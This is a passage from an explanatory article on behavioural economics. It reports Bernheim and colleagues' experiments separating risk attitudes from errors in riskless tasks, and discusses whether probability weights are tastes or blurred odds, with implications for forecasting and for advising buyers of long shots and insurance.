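Bernheim and colleagues then asked people why they had felt unsure. For 50 per cent of the doubtful choices between gambles, the top reason was that the chosen option was risky. Riskiness describes the gamble and doesn't mean that they regretted choosing it. A top reason suggested a poor decision for only 22 per cent of the doubtful choices.

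The parallel between risky and riskless tasks was fragile. The table shows how often people chose the safe option when it was a sure sum, and how much that share fell in the scaled-down tasks. For the riskless tasks, it gives the same figures for the option in the same position.

| Version of the experiment | Gambles: safe choices | Gambles: fall when scaled | Riskless tasks: "safe" choices | Riskless tasks: fall when scaled | Riskless tasks: wrong choices |
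|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all the choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points | 24% |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points | 11% |
| Format like Oprea's | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points | 31% |
| Format like Oprea's, with reminders that there is no risk | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points | 27% |

Making the absence of risk obvious nearly removes the pattern from the riskless tasks and leaves it in the gambles. Among people who filled in the tables first, the pattern was concentrated in riskless tasks that their tables showed they had mistaken for gambles. The "safe" share was 71 per cent in those tasks and 53 per cent elsewhere. In the last row people still chose wrongly 27 per cent of the time, but their errors no longer looked like caution.

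This is good evidence against treating caution and the common ratio effect as arithmetic errors that people also make when there is no risk. But it addresses only part of Oprea's case, because Oprea studied the whole pattern of valuations, including losses and long shots, while Bernheim and colleagues studied choices over gains of up to 30 dollars. It also doesn't settle the question of blurred odds. In one follow-up, 82 per cent of people said that they had calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48 per cent said so for the gambles. People who calculate in the riskless tasks but go by feel with the gambles may have blurred odds only for the gambles.

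### Forecasts and advice

Whether weights are tastes or blurred odds matters little for forecasting choices like those already observed, since the fitted curve is the same. If conditions change, a person's weights should stay the same if they are tastes, but blurred odds depend on the noise and on the chances the person is used to. With $\beta$ still at 0.6 but a usual chance of 2 per cent, as might be the case for someone who deals with rare accidents all day, a 10 per cent chance feels like 5 per cent instead of 17. If weights do reflect blurred odds, the weighting curve should straighten when people see the odds more clearly or have more practice, and weights from an experiment with chances of 5 to 95 per cent may not predict demand for flood insurance well.

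The difference matters more for advice. Suppose somebody wants to pay 15 dollars for a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars, which is worth 10 dollars on average. If the weight of 0.17 is a taste, the gamble is worth 17 dollars to them and an adviser has no reason to interfere. If they are misperceiving the odds, they are about to overpay by 5 dollars, and the adviser should help them see the odds more clearly and then ask again. The same applies to a customer who pays several times the average loss to insure a phone.

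If people change their choice after being told the average payoff, that doesn't prove the first choice was a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues point out that people may take the statement as a hint about what they ought to choose. They want a high standard of proof before anybody overrules a free choice, and of the three methods they accept only documented misunderstanding as grounds for doing so. On present evidence, this standard protects most cautious choices over small sums. It gives much less protection to people who buy long shots, because the weight on a tiny chance is the part of the curve that depends most on how well they understand the number.
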